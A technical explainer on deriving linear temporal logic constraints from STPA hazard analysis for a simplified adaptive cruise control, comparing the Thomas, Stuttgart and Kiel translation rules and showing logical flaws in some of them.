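# Temporal-logic constraints derived from hazard analysis for automated-vehicle controllers, and what they guarantee

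## Background: hazard analysis, controllers and temporal logic

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could do harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a controller, either a person or a program, sends a command it should have withheld or withholds one that was needed. An STPA of an automated vehicle lists commands and the circumstances in which sending or withholding each one would be dangerous. Engineers can write these entries as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of steps, and use them as constraints on the vehicle's controller. Programs can check a model of the controller against these constraints or build a model from them.

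STPA is based on an accident model by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015) point out in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* that older methods such as fault tree analysis date from before computers were common in engineered systems. Software does not wear out, so its faults are present in the requirements, design or code from the start. They do harm only when the program controls something, such as a car.

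### A cruise control that follows the car ahead

Two computer scientists at Kiel University, Petzold and von Hanxleden, in *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis* (2025), work with a deliberately small example, a simplified adaptive cruise control. The car follows another car, and its software can send three commands: accelerate, decelerate and stop. STPA calls such commands control actions. The software has one variable to go on, the distance to the car ahead, which it sorts into four values:

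- accDist: the gap is larger than the safe distance, and the car should accelerate.
- safeDist: the gap equals the safe distance.
- brakeDist: the gap lies between a minimum and the safe distance, and the car should decelerate.
- stopDist: the gap is at or below the minimum, and the car should stop.

The example omits steering, speed limits and cars that cut in from the next lane, so it is a poor model of a motorway, but each step of the method is easy to see.

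### The four steps of STPA

The standard manual, Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), divides the analysis into four steps. In the first, analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent. A loss involves something that stakeholders value and are unwilling to lose, such as a life, the vehicle or, in some analyses, a company's reputation. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. One of the handbook's sample hazards, that the vehicle fails to keep a safe distance from terrain and other obstacles, applies unchanged to the cruise control. Sudden braking by the driver in front is not a hazard in this sense, because the designers of the cruise control cannot influence it, whereas they have some influence over the gap. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, that the vehicle must keep a safe distance.

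The next step is the control structure, a diagram of which controller commands what and which information comes back. For the cruise control it is a single loop. The software sends its three commands down to the engine and the brakes, and a sensor sends the measured distance back up. A downward arrow means only that a channel for the command exists, not that the command will be carried out.

In the third step the analysts go through the control actions one by one and look for unsafe control actions, those that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The *STPA Handbook* has four categories, and two of them bundle several errors of timing together. Petzold and von Hanxleden split the bundles, leave out commands sent in the wrong order, and arrive at six types. On the cruise control they look like this:

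- Provided: the controller sends accelerate when the gap is brakeDist.
- Not provided: the controller does not send decelerate when the gap is brakeDist.
- Too early: the controller sends accelerate while the gap is still safeDist, just before the car ahead pulls away.
- Too late: the gap shrinks to brakeDist, and the controller sends decelerate only some steps afterwards.
- Applied too long: the controller rightly accelerates at accDist, then goes on accelerating after the gap has closed to the safe distance.
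- Stopped too soon: the controller starts to decelerate at brakeDist and gives up while the gap is still brakeDist.

Five of these come from Petzold and von Hanxleden, whose selection omits "too early". "Applied too long" and "stopped too soon" apply only to commands that last. If the controller sent separate signals to start and stop braking, the analysts would instead ask whether the stop signal came too early or too late. The six types have no official interpretation, which matters little in a table meant for engineers but a good deal once the entries become formulas.

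The analysis assumes the worst case. Accelerating at brakeDist stays on the list even if the car has a separate emergency brake that would probably prevent the crash, since nobody would want the cruise control to do it anyway. Negating each entry gives a constraint on the controller. In this example, the controller must not send accelerate when the gap is brakeDist.

The fourth step identifies causes, in the form of loss scenarios. Some scenarios explain why the controller would send the wrong command. For example, a dirty sensor keeps reporting a large gap after the car ahead has slowed, so the software accelerates. Other scenarios involve no unsafe control action: the software sends the decelerate command in time, but the brakes respond slowly and the car gets too close. A constraint on commands cannot rule out this second kind of accident, because the controller's commands were correct.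 Scenarios are also the least structured part of the method. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes giving them a fixed structure like that of unsafe control actions, partly because newcomers get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

### The process model and the context table

A controller acts on stored information about the world, which may be wrong. STPA calls the stored variables the process model, and STPA literature also calls them the controller's "beliefs". The cruise control's process model contains only the variable dist. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Vibration in the legs as they deploy produces a touchdown signal in mid-air, the computer's process model switches to "on the ground", and the computer disables the thruster. The lander crashes, although disabling the thruster would have been correct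 if the spacecraft had been on the ground.

A context is a combination of values of such variables. The *STPA Handbook* requires the context of an unsafe control action to be the actual state, not what the controller takes it to be. "The controller accelerates when the gap is brakeDist" is a proper entry, but "The controller accelerates because it wrongly takes the gap to be accDist" describes a cause and belongs with the loss scenarios. The formulas blur this distinction, because a formula about the cruise control's software can refer to the gap only through the variable dist. It constrains what the software does when dist has the value brakeDist, but whether the gap really is brakeDist at that moment depends on the sensor.

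Analysts list every context in a context table so that they don't overlook any. Each row holds one combination of values, and for each row they decide whether sending or withholding the command is hazardous. The table below covers two of the commands.

| Value of dist | Is sending accelerate hazardous? | Is withholding decelerate hazardous? |
|---|---|---|
| accDist | No | No |
| safeDist | A matter of judgement | No |
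| brakeDist | Yes | Yes |
| stopDist | Yes | No, provided the controller sends stop |

The row for brakeDist is in Petzold and von Hanxleden; the other rows follow from their description of what the car should do. That description leaves the analyst to decide whether accelerating at safeDist is unsafe. Accelerating there shrinks the gap towards brakeDist, but a short burst may do no harm.

With one variable the table has four rows, but each added variable multiplies that number. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, who analyse their own cruise control, combine distance with speed and further variables. Three values for speed (below, at or above the one the driver set) would turn four rows into twelve, and a brake pedal that is either pressed or not would make it twenty-four. For large software they therefore use a software-testing technique that tries every combination of values for any two or three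 variables without trying every combination of all of them.

### Traces and the five operators

A constraint such as "must not stop decelerating too soon" concerns the order of events, so its formal version is stated over traces. A trace is one run of the system, written as a sequence of steps, each with an input, a controller state and an output. The formulas mention only the inputs and outputs, so the states can be omitted. Here is a trace of the cruise control.

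| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (dist) | accDist | safeDist | brakeDist | safeDist |
| Output (command) | accelerate | none | decelerate | none |

LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, describes infinite traces, so step 3 repeats forever. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same convention in its examples. An LTL formula consists of simple statements about one step ("the controller sends stop"), the ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and operators that move along the trace, five of which matter here. Below, p and q stand for any formulas, and the examples start at step 0.

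- G p ("globally", or always) holds if p holds at the present step and at every later one. On this trace, G(the controller does not send stop) is true. G(the controller does not send accelerate) is false because of step 0.
- F p ("finally", or eventually) holds if p holds at the present step or at some later one. F(the controller sends decelerate) is true, thanks to step 2.
- X p ("next") holds if p holds one step on. X(dist is safeDist) is true. X(the controller sends decelerate) is false, since that command comes two steps on, but XX(the controller sends decelerate) is true.
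- p U q ("until") holds if q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that. (The controller does not send decelerate) U (dist is brakeDist) is true: the gap becomes brakeDist at step 2, and there is no decelerate at steps 0 and 1. At step 2 the controller does send decelerate, and this does not matter, because p need not hold at the step where q becomes true.
- p R q ("release") holds if q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds, or for ever if p never does. (dist is safeDist) R (dist is not brakeDist) is true. The gap is not brakeDist at steps 0 and 1, step 1 brings safeDist, and from then on the obligation is gone, so that brakeDist at step 2 breaks nothing.

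The operator U differs from the English word "until" in two ways. First, p U q is false if q never happens, whereas "I will wait until noon" is true even if noon never comes and I go on waiting. On the trace above, (the controller does not send stop) U (dist is stopDist) is false because the gap never becomes stopDist, even though the controller never sends stop. Second, p can remain true after q becomes true. With release, written p R q, q must still hold at the step where p becomes true, and p may never become true. Release is nevertheless the dual of until, since *Time to Reason* (2026) and most textbooks define p R q as "not (not-p U not-q)".

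An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. So "If dist is brakeDist, then the controller sends decelerate" is true at every step where dist has another value, whatever the controller does there. The statement holds at all four steps of the trace but constrains the controller only at step 2.

Temporal operators can be nested. Lee and Seshia's (2011) lecture slides define each operator over suffixes, the parts of a trace left after cutting off its beginning, which makes nested formulas easy to read. FG p means that p always holds on some suffix. FG(dist is safeDist) is true because the gap stays at safeDist from step 3 on. GF p means that p holds at some point in every suffix. GF(the controller sends decelerate) is false because the controller sends no decelerate after step 2.

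LTL formulas are compact and easy to get wrong. Greenman and colleagues tested two classes of 90 and 57 students, then 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and finally had 11 students think aloud while answering the questions. The researchers made errors similar to the students', and the most common source of errors was translating from English into LTL. An engineer with a list of unsafe control actions has to do the same translation, and a model checker cannot detect that a formula means something its author did not intend. This is a good argument for Petzold and von Hanxleden's approach, which generates the formulas from the hazard analysis by fixed rules.

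### Safety and liveness

Logicians classify formulas by how they can be violated. A safety property is one whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. It is usually summarized as "nothing bad ever happens", as in the University of Iowa's *Liveness Requirements*. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, and no finite trace can violate it.

*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) describes a reading of LTL for an observer who sees the trace one step at a time. A formula counts as true or false only when no continuation of the trace could change the answer. G(the controller does not send accelerate) is false after step 0. F(the controller sends decelerate) is undecided after steps 0 and 1, and true after step 2. No finite observation could have shown it to be false, because decelerate might always have come at the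 next step. The observer can see that "p until q" has failed if p stops holding before q arrives, but not if p keeps holding and q never arrives.

A liveness property that only requires a car to decelerate eventually is of little use for braking, because decelerating an hour from now satisfies it. "Decelerate within the next two steps" is much more useful, and it is a safety property because we can detect a violation after two steps. Liveness properties, or something like them, are useful for requiring progress, since a controller that never sends an accelerate command obeys every prohibition on accelerating but never gets the car to its destination. For this reason, *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) adds desired control actions to STPA. These record that the controller should send or withhold a command so that the system reaches its goal.

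### Statecharts and model checking

A finite state machine has a fixed number of states and moves between them when its inputs satisfy the condition on a transition. A statechart, which David Harel introduced in 1987, extends such a machine with variables, states that contain their own machines, and machines that run in parallel. The cruise control needs four states, one for each command and one for sending nothing. For example, it moves from the accelerate state to the decelerate state when the gap is brakeDist, and its output changes on entering the new state. Petzold and von Hanxleden put this machine on a LEGO robot, nested inside a larger one that reads the sensor, calculates the safe distance and drives the motors. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues call a statechart a safe behaviour model if it contains only the process-model variables that affect the safety of the commands and its transitions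 satisfy the constraints from STPA.

Model checking is an automatic search through all behaviours of such a finite model. For LTL, the model checker usually negates the formula and turns the negation into a Büchi automaton, which accepts exactly those infinite traces that violate the original formula. It then runs the automaton in lockstep with the model and looks for a trace that both allow. If it finds one, it returns that trace as a counterexample; otherwise, every behaviour of the model satisfies the formula. Suppose that a designer forgot every transition out of the accelerate state. The model would then violate the rule that the controller never sends accelerate at brakeDist, and the checker would return a trace that an engineer can easily read: accDist and accelerate at step 0, brakeDist and accelerate at step 1. Manual testing might also find this error, but only if somebody thought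 to try that case, whereas the search covers the whole model.

### From a true formula to a safe vehicle

The word "safety" in "safety property" refers to the form of a formula. "The radio never switches on" is a safety property, and so is the rule against accelerating at brakeDist. A car whose software always obeys that rule can still hit the car ahead because its sensor was dirty or the road was wet. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues make the general point that correct software does not ensure that the system operates safely.

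The argument from hazard analysis to a safe car depends on four claims. First, the list of unsafe control actions must contain the dangerous cases; if the analysts never thought of a car cutting in, no formula will cover it. Second, each formula must mean what its entry on the list means. Third, the model must satisfy the formulas, and this is the claim that model checking or construction by rule can settle. Fourth, the code in the car must behave like the model. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues report that in their earlier work they built the model by hand from the specification and could not be sure that it matched the software. One remedy is to extract the model from the source code.

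The last claim is that correct commands will keep the real gap large enough, given the speeds of both cars, the brakes and the delay between measuring and acting. The four values of dist include none of these factors. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) describes engineers' choice between discrete models, which suit automatic checking, and high-precision models of physical motion, which suit the low-level decisions needed to control a vehicle's actuators.

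## Writing unsafe and required control actions as formulas

An unsafe control action starts out as an English sentence in a table, such as "the controller sends accelerate when the gap is brakeDist". Before a program can turn the sentence into a formula, someone has to decide what its parts are and what phrases like "too late" mean. John Thomas, a researcher at MIT, defined the parts and gave unsafe control actions a mathematical form in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012), a report for Sandia National Laboratories. He developed this form further in a doctoral thesis of the same title (Thomas, 2013). Two German groups later wrote rules for translating the entries into LTL, one at the University of Stuttgart in 2016 and one at Kiel in 2024 and 2025. Their rules use the same formula for a command that the controller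 must not send, but differ on withheld commands and timing.

### Thomas's formalisation

Thomas splits an unsafe control action into four parts:

- the controller that can send the command
- the type, which is either "provided" or "not provided"
- the command
- the context

In "the train door controller provides the open door command while the train is moving", the context is that the train is moving. The four parts together describe an unsafe control action only if they can cause one of the hazards the analysts listed at the start.

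Since the parts come from finite lists, a program can generate every combination. The cruise control has one controller, two types, three commands and four values of dist, which makes 24 candidates. Engineers then delete the candidates that cannot cause a hazard. Thomas calls this a trimming exercise, because engineers never have to add an entry as long as the process model contains every relevant variable. A program could do the trimming too, but it would need a complete and accurate model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which engineers rarely have early in a project.

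The entries that survive define two hazard conditions, one for sending a command and one for withholding it:

- HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if hazard H results when controller SC sends command CA in context Co.
- HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if hazard H results when controller SC does not send command CA in context Co.

From these Thomas derives the required behaviour, a function R(SC, CA, Co) that is true if the controller must send the command in that context. R must satisfy two conditions for every hazard, controller, command and context. In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and → "if … then".

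HP(H, SC, CA, Co) → ¬R(SC, CA, Co)

HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) → R(SC, CA, Co)

A program can find R by choosing true or false for each context so that both conditions hold. For the cruise control at brakeDist, R is false for accelerate because sending it is hazardous, and true for decelerate because withholding it is hazardous. At accDist, neither condition determines the value for accelerate, because the car doesn't collide with anything whether or not it speeds up.

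The definition has a small gap. If R is true when the controller is *required* to send a command, then ¬R means only that it need not, so a controller that accelerated at brakeDist anyway would break no condition. Thomas closes the gap by explaining that the control algorithm must not send the command in such a context. R therefore also serves as the control algorithm, and the controller sends a command in exactly the contexts where R is true. On this reading, we can write the two conditions in LTL as G(v → ¬a) and G(v → a), where v means that the context holds and a means that the controller is sending the command.

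Sometimes no R exists, because both sending and withholding a command are hazardous in the same context. Thomas adds a check for this:

HP(H1, SC, CA, Co) → ¬HNP(H2, SC, CA, Co)

In the slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas uses the example of a valve that isolates the steam line in a nuclear power plant. Closing it contains a leak but also removes a route for cooling. Four two-valued variables give 16 contexts, and in seven of them a tube or pipe has ruptured and the other cooling systems are inadequate. In those seven, leaving the valve open risks contaminating another part of the plant, but closing it cuts off the only cooling that still works. A program can flag these conflicts, but engineers have to decide how to resolve them. Thomas suggests that it may be best to keep the valve open until the operators find a solution.

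### Functional goals in Thomas's version

Thomas brings the system's goals into the same framework by adding a function FP(F, SC, CA, Co). It is true if the system can achieve its function F only when controller SC sends command CA in context Co. Two more conditions follow:

FP(F, SC, CA, Co) → R(SC, CA, Co)

HP(H, SC, CA, Co) → ¬FP(F, SC, CA, Co)

The first makes the controller send what the function needs. The second is another check for conflicts, this time between a hazard and a goal. For the train doors, the resulting requirement is that the controller must send the open command when

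The condition is (the train is stopped) ∧ (it is aligned with a platform ∨ there is an emergency ∨ the doors are closing on a person).

The clauses for an emergency and for a person in the doorway are there for safety. Leaving the doors closed at a routine stop leads to none of the listed hazards, so the platform clause is there to let passengers get off.

The 2012 report includes FP, so functional goals were part of formal STPA twelve years before the Kiel researchers introduced desired control actions. But FP covers only commands that the controller must send to meet the goal, not those it should withhold to meet the goal, such as a command to accelerate when the car is already going faster than the driver asked.

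R also leaves out timing, because it depends only on the context at a single moment. Thomas records timing in two extra columns of the context table, "hazardous if provided too early" and "hazardous if provided too late". In the train example, the controller should open the doors of a stopped train in an emergency, but opening them too late is hazardous. Thomas proposes either including this information in the context or turning it into separate timing constraints, but neither proposal defines "too late".

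### The Stuttgart rules

In *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) translate the entries of Thomas's context tables into LTL so that a model checker can verify a state machine against the formulas before they generate test cases from it. Their "refined unsafe control action" also has four parts, though different ones: the command, the combination of values, whether sending or withholding the command is hazardous, and, for sending, whether the hazard arises at any time, too early or too late.

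Their software fits these parts into a fixed sentence and rewrites it twice. For the cruise control, "accelerate provided any time is hazardous when dist = brakeDist" becomes "accelerate must not be provided any time when dist = brakeDist", and that becomes a formula. These are the four rules, with v for the combination of values and a for sending the command:

| Type | Stuttgart formula |
|---|---|
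| Provided (at any time) | G(v → ¬a) |
| Provided too early | G((a → v) ∧ ¬(a U v)) |
| Provided too late | G((v → a) ∧ ¬(v U a)) |
| Not provided | G(v → X a) |

The rule for "provided" forbids the controller from sending the command at any step where the context holds. In the timing rules, a means that the controller sends the command and v means that the context holds. The "too early" rule combines a → v, which allows the command only while the context holds, with ¬(a U v), which is meant to exclude runs in which the controller is already sending the command when the context begins to hold. The "too late" rule swaps a and v. Petzold and von Hanxleden reject both timing rules because they also exclude traces on which the command comes at the right moment.

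The rule for "not provided" contains an X, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner explain as requiring the command at the next time step without any delay. Petzold and von Hanxleden cite the same 2016 paper but quote the rule as G(v → a), without the X, which is not equivalent. Suppose that a is the command to decelerate and that v holds only at step 0, because the gap is brakeDist then and safeDist from step 1 on. G(v → X a) requires the controller to decelerate only at step 1, when the gap is safe again, whereas G(v → a) requires it only at step 0. A controller that brakes only at step 0 therefore satisfies G(v → a) and violates G(v → X a). Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's version would suit a controller that reads its sensor at one step and responds at the next, whereas in Petzold and von Hanxleden's traces input and output belong to the same step.

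Fixed rules for translating requirements into formulas do not prevent every error. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner illustrate their rules with a train door that must not close on a person. In the English requirement, the door is open, the train is stopped and aligned with the platform, and a person is in the doorway, but the formula they print gives the door state as closed. A model checker would accept this formula and check the wrong situation.

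The rules also cover less than the informal analysis they start from. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ask analysts to look for commands sent out of sequence, stopped too soon or continued too long, but give no formula for any of these.

### The Kiel formulas, one type at a time

Petzold and von Hanxleden keep the Stuttgart rule for "provided", replace the other three rules and add two more. Five of the six unsafe control actions listed earlier for the cruise control come from their 2025 paper, which numbers them UCA1 to UCA5. UCA1 and UCA2 concern accelerate, with the contexts brakeDist and accDist, and the other three concern decelerate at brakeDist.

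For each formula, the table shows a short trace that it allows and one that it rules out. Each step gives the gap and then the command. After the last step shown, the gap stays at safeDist and the controller sends nothing. None of the five entries is of the "too early" type, so that row uses the example of accelerating just before the car ahead pulls away.

| Type | Allowed trace | Forbidden trace |
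|---|---|---|
| Provided (UCA1) | brakeDist, decelerate | brakeDist, accelerate |
| Not provided (UCA3) | brakeDist, none; brakeDist, decelerate | brakeDist, none; brakeDist, none |
| Too late (UCA5) | safeDist, none; brakeDist, decelerate; brakeDist, none | safeDist, none; brakeDist, none; brakeDist, decelerate |
| Too early | safeDist, none; accDist, accelerate | safeDist, accelerate; accDist, accelerate |
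| Applied too long (UCA2) | accDist, accelerate; safeDist, none | accDist, accelerate; safeDist, accelerate |
| Stopped too soon (UCA4) | brakeDist, decelerate; brakeDist, decelerate | brakeDist, decelerate; brakeDist, none |

For "provided" the formula is G(v → ¬a), as at Stuttgart. In the translations below, "accelerate" and "decelerate" stand for "the controller sends accelerate" and "the controller sends decelerate". UCA1 becomes

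G(dist = brakeDist → ¬accelerate).

"Not provided" is harder, because the phrase has two meanings. It could mean that the controller must send the command at every step at which the context holds. Or it could mean that the controller must send it at least once during each unbroken stretch in which the context holds. Petzold and von Hanxleden choose "at least once". Their reason is that the every-step reading already prevents the command from coming too late or stopping too soon, so that the types would overlap. The formula for "at least once" has two parts joined by "and":

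v → ((a R v) ∧ F a)

G((¬v ∧ X v) → X((a R v) ∧ F a))

Both contain the same requirement, (a R v) ∧ F a. The release formula a R v is false if the context ends before the controller sends the command. It is true if the context lasts forever and the command is never sent, so F a is included to exclude that case. Together they are equivalent to v U (v ∧ a), which means that the context holds until a step at which it still holds and the controller sends the command.

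The rest of the formula determines when the demand applies. The condition ¬v ∧ X v picks out the last step before the context begins, and the X after the arrow moves the demand one step on, to where the context starts. A trace that begins in the context has no such step before it, so the first part of the formula covers that case separately. UCA3 in full is

(dist = brakeDist → ((decelerate R dist = brakeDist) ∧ F decelerate)) ∧ G((¬(dist = brakeDist) ∧ X(dist = brakeDist)) → X((decelerate R dist = brakeDist) ∧ F decelerate)).

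The right meaning depends on the command. "At least once" is enough for a one-off signal, such as a request that the driver take over, but it is too weak for braking. If the gap stays at brakeDist for a hundred steps and the controller decelerates only at the hundredth, it still satisfies the formula for UCA3. An analyst who wants prompt and continuous braking also has to add entries for "too late" and "stopped too soon", as Petzold and von Hanxleden do in UCA5 and UCA4. This keeps the types of unsafe control action separate, but if the analyst forgets one of the entries, the formulas don't rule out that behavior.

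PASTA, the group's STPA tool, uses the every-step reading that the text of the 2024 paper sets aside. The paper includes the formulas PASTA generated for another cruise control, and in them the "not provided" entries appear as plain G(v → a).

The formula for "too late" is

(v → a) ∧ G(¬v → X(v → a)).

Whenever the context does not hold at one step and does hold at the next, the controller must send the command at that next step. The part before the G covers a context that holds from step 0. Later steps of the same stretch don't matter, which is why the allowed trace in the table may end with brakeDist and no command. UCA5 becomes

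(dist = brakeDist → decelerate) ∧ G(¬(dist = brakeDist) → X(dist = brakeDist → decelerate)).

Under the formula, an action is too late if it comes even one step late, however short the step is. An engineer who can accept a delay of three steps has to write a different formula.

For "too early" the formula is

G((¬v ∧ X v) → ¬a).

The controller must not send the command at the last step before the context begins. With accelerate as the command and dist = accDist as the context, the formula is G((¬(dist = accDist) ∧ X(dist = accDist)) → ¬accelerate). Petzold and von Hanxleden could not build this constraint into their state machines because it depends on the next value of dist, which the controller does not know yet.

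"Applied too long" concerns a command that was right when the controller began to send it:

G((v ∧ a) → X(¬v → ¬a)).

If the controller is sending the command in the context, and the context is gone at the next step, the command must be gone too. The controller may stop earlier. UCA2 becomes

G((dist = accDist ∧ accelerate) → X(¬(dist = accDist) → ¬accelerate)).

In UCA1, which has the type "provided", the context is the dangerous situation, in which the command must not be given. For "applied too long" and "too early", the context is the situation in which the command is appropriate, and the danger lies just outside it. Suppose an analyst thinks of accelerating at brakeDist as "accelerating too long" and enters brakeDist as the context. The resulting formula would allow acceleration throughout brakeDist and would be violated only if the acceleration continued afterwards. The English wording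 of UCA2, in which the car accelerates too long "when the distance is above the safe distance", makes this mistake easy to make.

The last formula, for "stopped too soon", looks almost the same:

G((v ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬v)).

If the controller is sending the command in the context and has stopped at the next step, then the context must have ended by that step. It is easier to read the other way round: X(¬a → ¬v) is equivalent to X(v → a), so a controller that has begun must go on for as long as the context holds. A controller that never begins satisfies it. UCA4 becomes

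G((dist = brakeDist ∧ decelerate) → X(¬decelerate → ¬(dist = brakeDist))).

### Desired control actions as formulas

None of the five translated entries requires the controller to accelerate. Petzold and von Hanxleden fill this gap with desired control actions, which analysts can enter while checking the contexts for unsafe control actions. Desired control actions have only two types, "provided" and "not provided", and need no new formulas.

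The translation uses the same formulas for desired control actions as for unsafe ones, but swaps "provided" and "not provided". If providing a command is *unsafe* in some context, the formula G(v → ¬a) keeps the controller from sending it. If providing it is *desired*, the formula has to make the controller send it, so the translation uses the formula for an unsafe control action of type "not provided". If withholding a command is desired, the translation uses G(v → ¬a).

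The 2024 cruise control, which also knows the speed that the driver has set, has one entry of each type. The first is that accelerate should be provided when the car is slower than the desired speed and the gap, measured in time, is greater than the safe gap. The formula that PASTA generates is

G((currentSpeed < desiredSpeed ∧ timeGap > safetyTimeGap) → accelerate).

The other entry is that accelerate should not be provided when the car is faster than the desired speed:

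G(currentSpeed > desiredSpeed → ¬accelerate).

The only hazard in this analysis is failing to keep a safe distance. Going faster than the driver asked does not count as one, so no unsafe control action would have produced the second formula. Thomas's FP would not have produced it either. The Kiel version adds this kind of formula to the functional goals of 2012.

The first formula again uses the every-step reading, although the paper also prescribes "at least once" for desired commands. The difference matters for progress, because under "at least once" a controller could accelerate for a single step on an empty road, do nothing for the next mile and still satisfy the formula. PASTA's version rules this out. An analyst using "at least once" could not rule it out with a further entry, because desired control actions have no type for a command that comes too late or stops too soon.

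Desired control actions can also contradict unsafe ones, for instance if one analyst wants the car to accelerate at safeDist and another lists that as unsafe. Thomas wrote a condition for such cases. Petzold and von Hanxleden assume the entries are consistent and leave analysts to remove conflicts before the translation, with help from PASTA. They also leave open whether specifying desired behaviour is part of a safety analyst's job.

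### Other readings of the six types

Petzold and von Hanxleden present their interpretation as one of several possible ones, since no official one exists, and leave open whether STPA practitioners will accept it.

An earlier proposal, *FSTPA-I* (Asare, Lach and Stankovic, 2013), gives quite different meanings to much the same list. It describes the system as a graph of states, with arrows for the commands that move it between states and a time window on each arrow. The engineer specifies which states and transitions are hazardous. A program then alters the graph one command at a time and looks for hazards in the result. For "omission" it makes the command impossible everywhere. For "commission" it allows the command in every safe state where it could physically occur. Sending a command too early counts as commission, and stopping it too soon counts as omission, since the command never takes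 effect. Sending it too late and continuing it too long combine the two.

Omission here means that the command never comes, in any state. Petzold and von Hanxleden discuss two other readings of "not provided", both about a single period in which a given context holds. The methods also divide the work differently. In Thomas's method, engineers judge each context, which Asare and colleagues call a potentially daunting task. Their example, in which the crew of the International Space Station catch a Japanese cargo spacecraft with a robotic arm, has 192 possible states with 14 possible transitions from each. In their own method, the program judges the contexts, but engineers must first specify the hazardous states and the timing of the commands.

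The spacecraft example also shows the risk of describing control actions informally. One command enables an emergency release, which lets the craft separate if the arm grips it badly. According to the original hazard analysis, sending this command too late would only delay the capture. Asare and colleagues object that if it arrives after the capture has begun, the craft may be unable to separate in an emergency. More generally, they argue that "too early" and "too late" have meaning only in relation to another event. The Kiel formulas meet this requirement because they must include v, whose beginning is the event. However, they measure time only in steps, whereas *FSTPA-I* uses windows in continuous time.

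More recent work has not converged on one list or one set of formulas. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) still sorts unsafe control actions into the handbook's four informal columns. One of its entries is that the human driver does not request control, for example after the car has left the conditions for which its automation was designed. One column includes commands "in the wrong order". Neither Stuttgart nor Kiel has a formula for these, because each of their formulas mentions a single command and a rule about order needs at least two. LTL could express such a rule, but the analyst would have to name the other command, and the entries have no place for it.

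*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), which applies STPA to a task unrelated to driving, uses its own four types of unsafe control action: not provided when needed, wrongly provided when not needed, incorrect timing and incorrect magnitude. Magnitude matters in a car because a controller can brake at the right moment but too gently. A formula built from v and a can represent only whether the controller sends the command. The cruise control works around this by treating two strengths of braking, decelerate and stop, as separate commands. A finer scale would need more commands and more entries.

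Formulas for driving commands can also come from sources other than hazard analysis. *SanDRA* (2025) translates actions such as accelerating or changing lane into a version of LTL for finite traces, modelled on earlier formal versions of traffic rules.

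## What logical analysis shows about the formulas

A formula produced by a translation rule can still be useless. It may forbid every run in which anything happens, or it may require the controller to act on the next sensor reading before receiving it. These faults follow from the definitions of the operators, so an engineer can find them before anyone models the controller. As before, v means that the context holds and a means that the controller is sending the command.

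### The Stuttgart timing rules

The Stuttgart rule for a command that comes too late is G((v → a) ∧ ¬(v U a)). In the entry for decelerating too late, v means "dist is brakeDist" and a means "the controller sends decelerate".

1. Suppose the controller decelerates at some step. Then v U a is true at that step, because "until" requires nothing more once its right-hand side holds. The formula requires v U a to be false at every step, so the controller never decelerates.
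2. Suppose the gap is brakeDist at some step. Then v → a requires the controller to decelerate there, which step 1 rules out. So the gap is never brakeDist.
3. Conversely, take any trace on which neither happens. There v → a is true because its "if" part is false, and v U a is false because a never comes, so the formula holds.

The rule is therefore equivalent to G(¬v ∧ ¬a), which means the context never arises and the controller never sends the command. The rule for "too early", G((a → v) ∧ ¬(a U v)), is the same formula with a and v swapped. Swapping them does not change G(¬v ∧ ¬a), so this rule is equivalent to it too.

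No controller can guarantee that the gap never shrinks to brakeDist, because the gap depends partly on the car ahead. A model checker would reject every model in which the gap can shrink that far, including one whose controller brakes perfectly.

Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024) object to these rules more mildly. They describe a trace on which the context holds and the controller sends the command at every step. The command is never late on this trace, yet the "too late" formula is false. They are right, but the problem is larger than they suggest, because the formula is false on every trace except those on which nothing happens.

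They also use a slightly different "until", in which p U q requires p to still hold at the step where q becomes true. Under this definition, the "too late" rule reduces to G ¬v, because if v held at some step, v → a would require a at the same step, making v U a true. By the same argument, the "too early" rule reduces to G ¬a. Neither formula expresses what an analyst means by "too late" or "too early".

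One of Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's requirements for their cruise control is that deceleration must not come too late when the car is in follow mode, the time gap is below the safe gap and the speed is above the desired speed. The formula printed for it has the form G(v → ¬a), which forbids decelerating in that situation. The model checker NuSMV reported that all formulas were satisfied. If it checked the formula as printed, the model either never decelerates in that situation or never gets into it. Their own "too late" rule gives a different formula, which would have failed on any model that ever decelerates, so they might have noticed the problem with the rule if they had applied it here.

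### "Too early" and the next input

The Kiel formula for "too early" is G((¬v ∧ X v) → ¬a). It forbids the command only at the last step before the context begins, which makes it easy to satisfy while sending the command early. Suppose that accelerating is appropriate only at accDist:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (dist) | safeDist | safeDist | accDist |
| Output (command) | accelerate | none | accelerate |

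The car accelerates at step 0, two steps early. The formula is still true because it constrains only step 1, when the controller sends nothing.

Because the formula refers to the next value of dist, a controller can also break it without any way of knowing. Suppose the gap is safeDist and the controller accelerates. If the next reading is accDist, the controller has broken the formula. Assume that the inputs are free, meaning that any value can follow any other. Then the controller is safe from this only if it never sends the command outside the context, which is the stronger formula

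G(¬v → ¬a).

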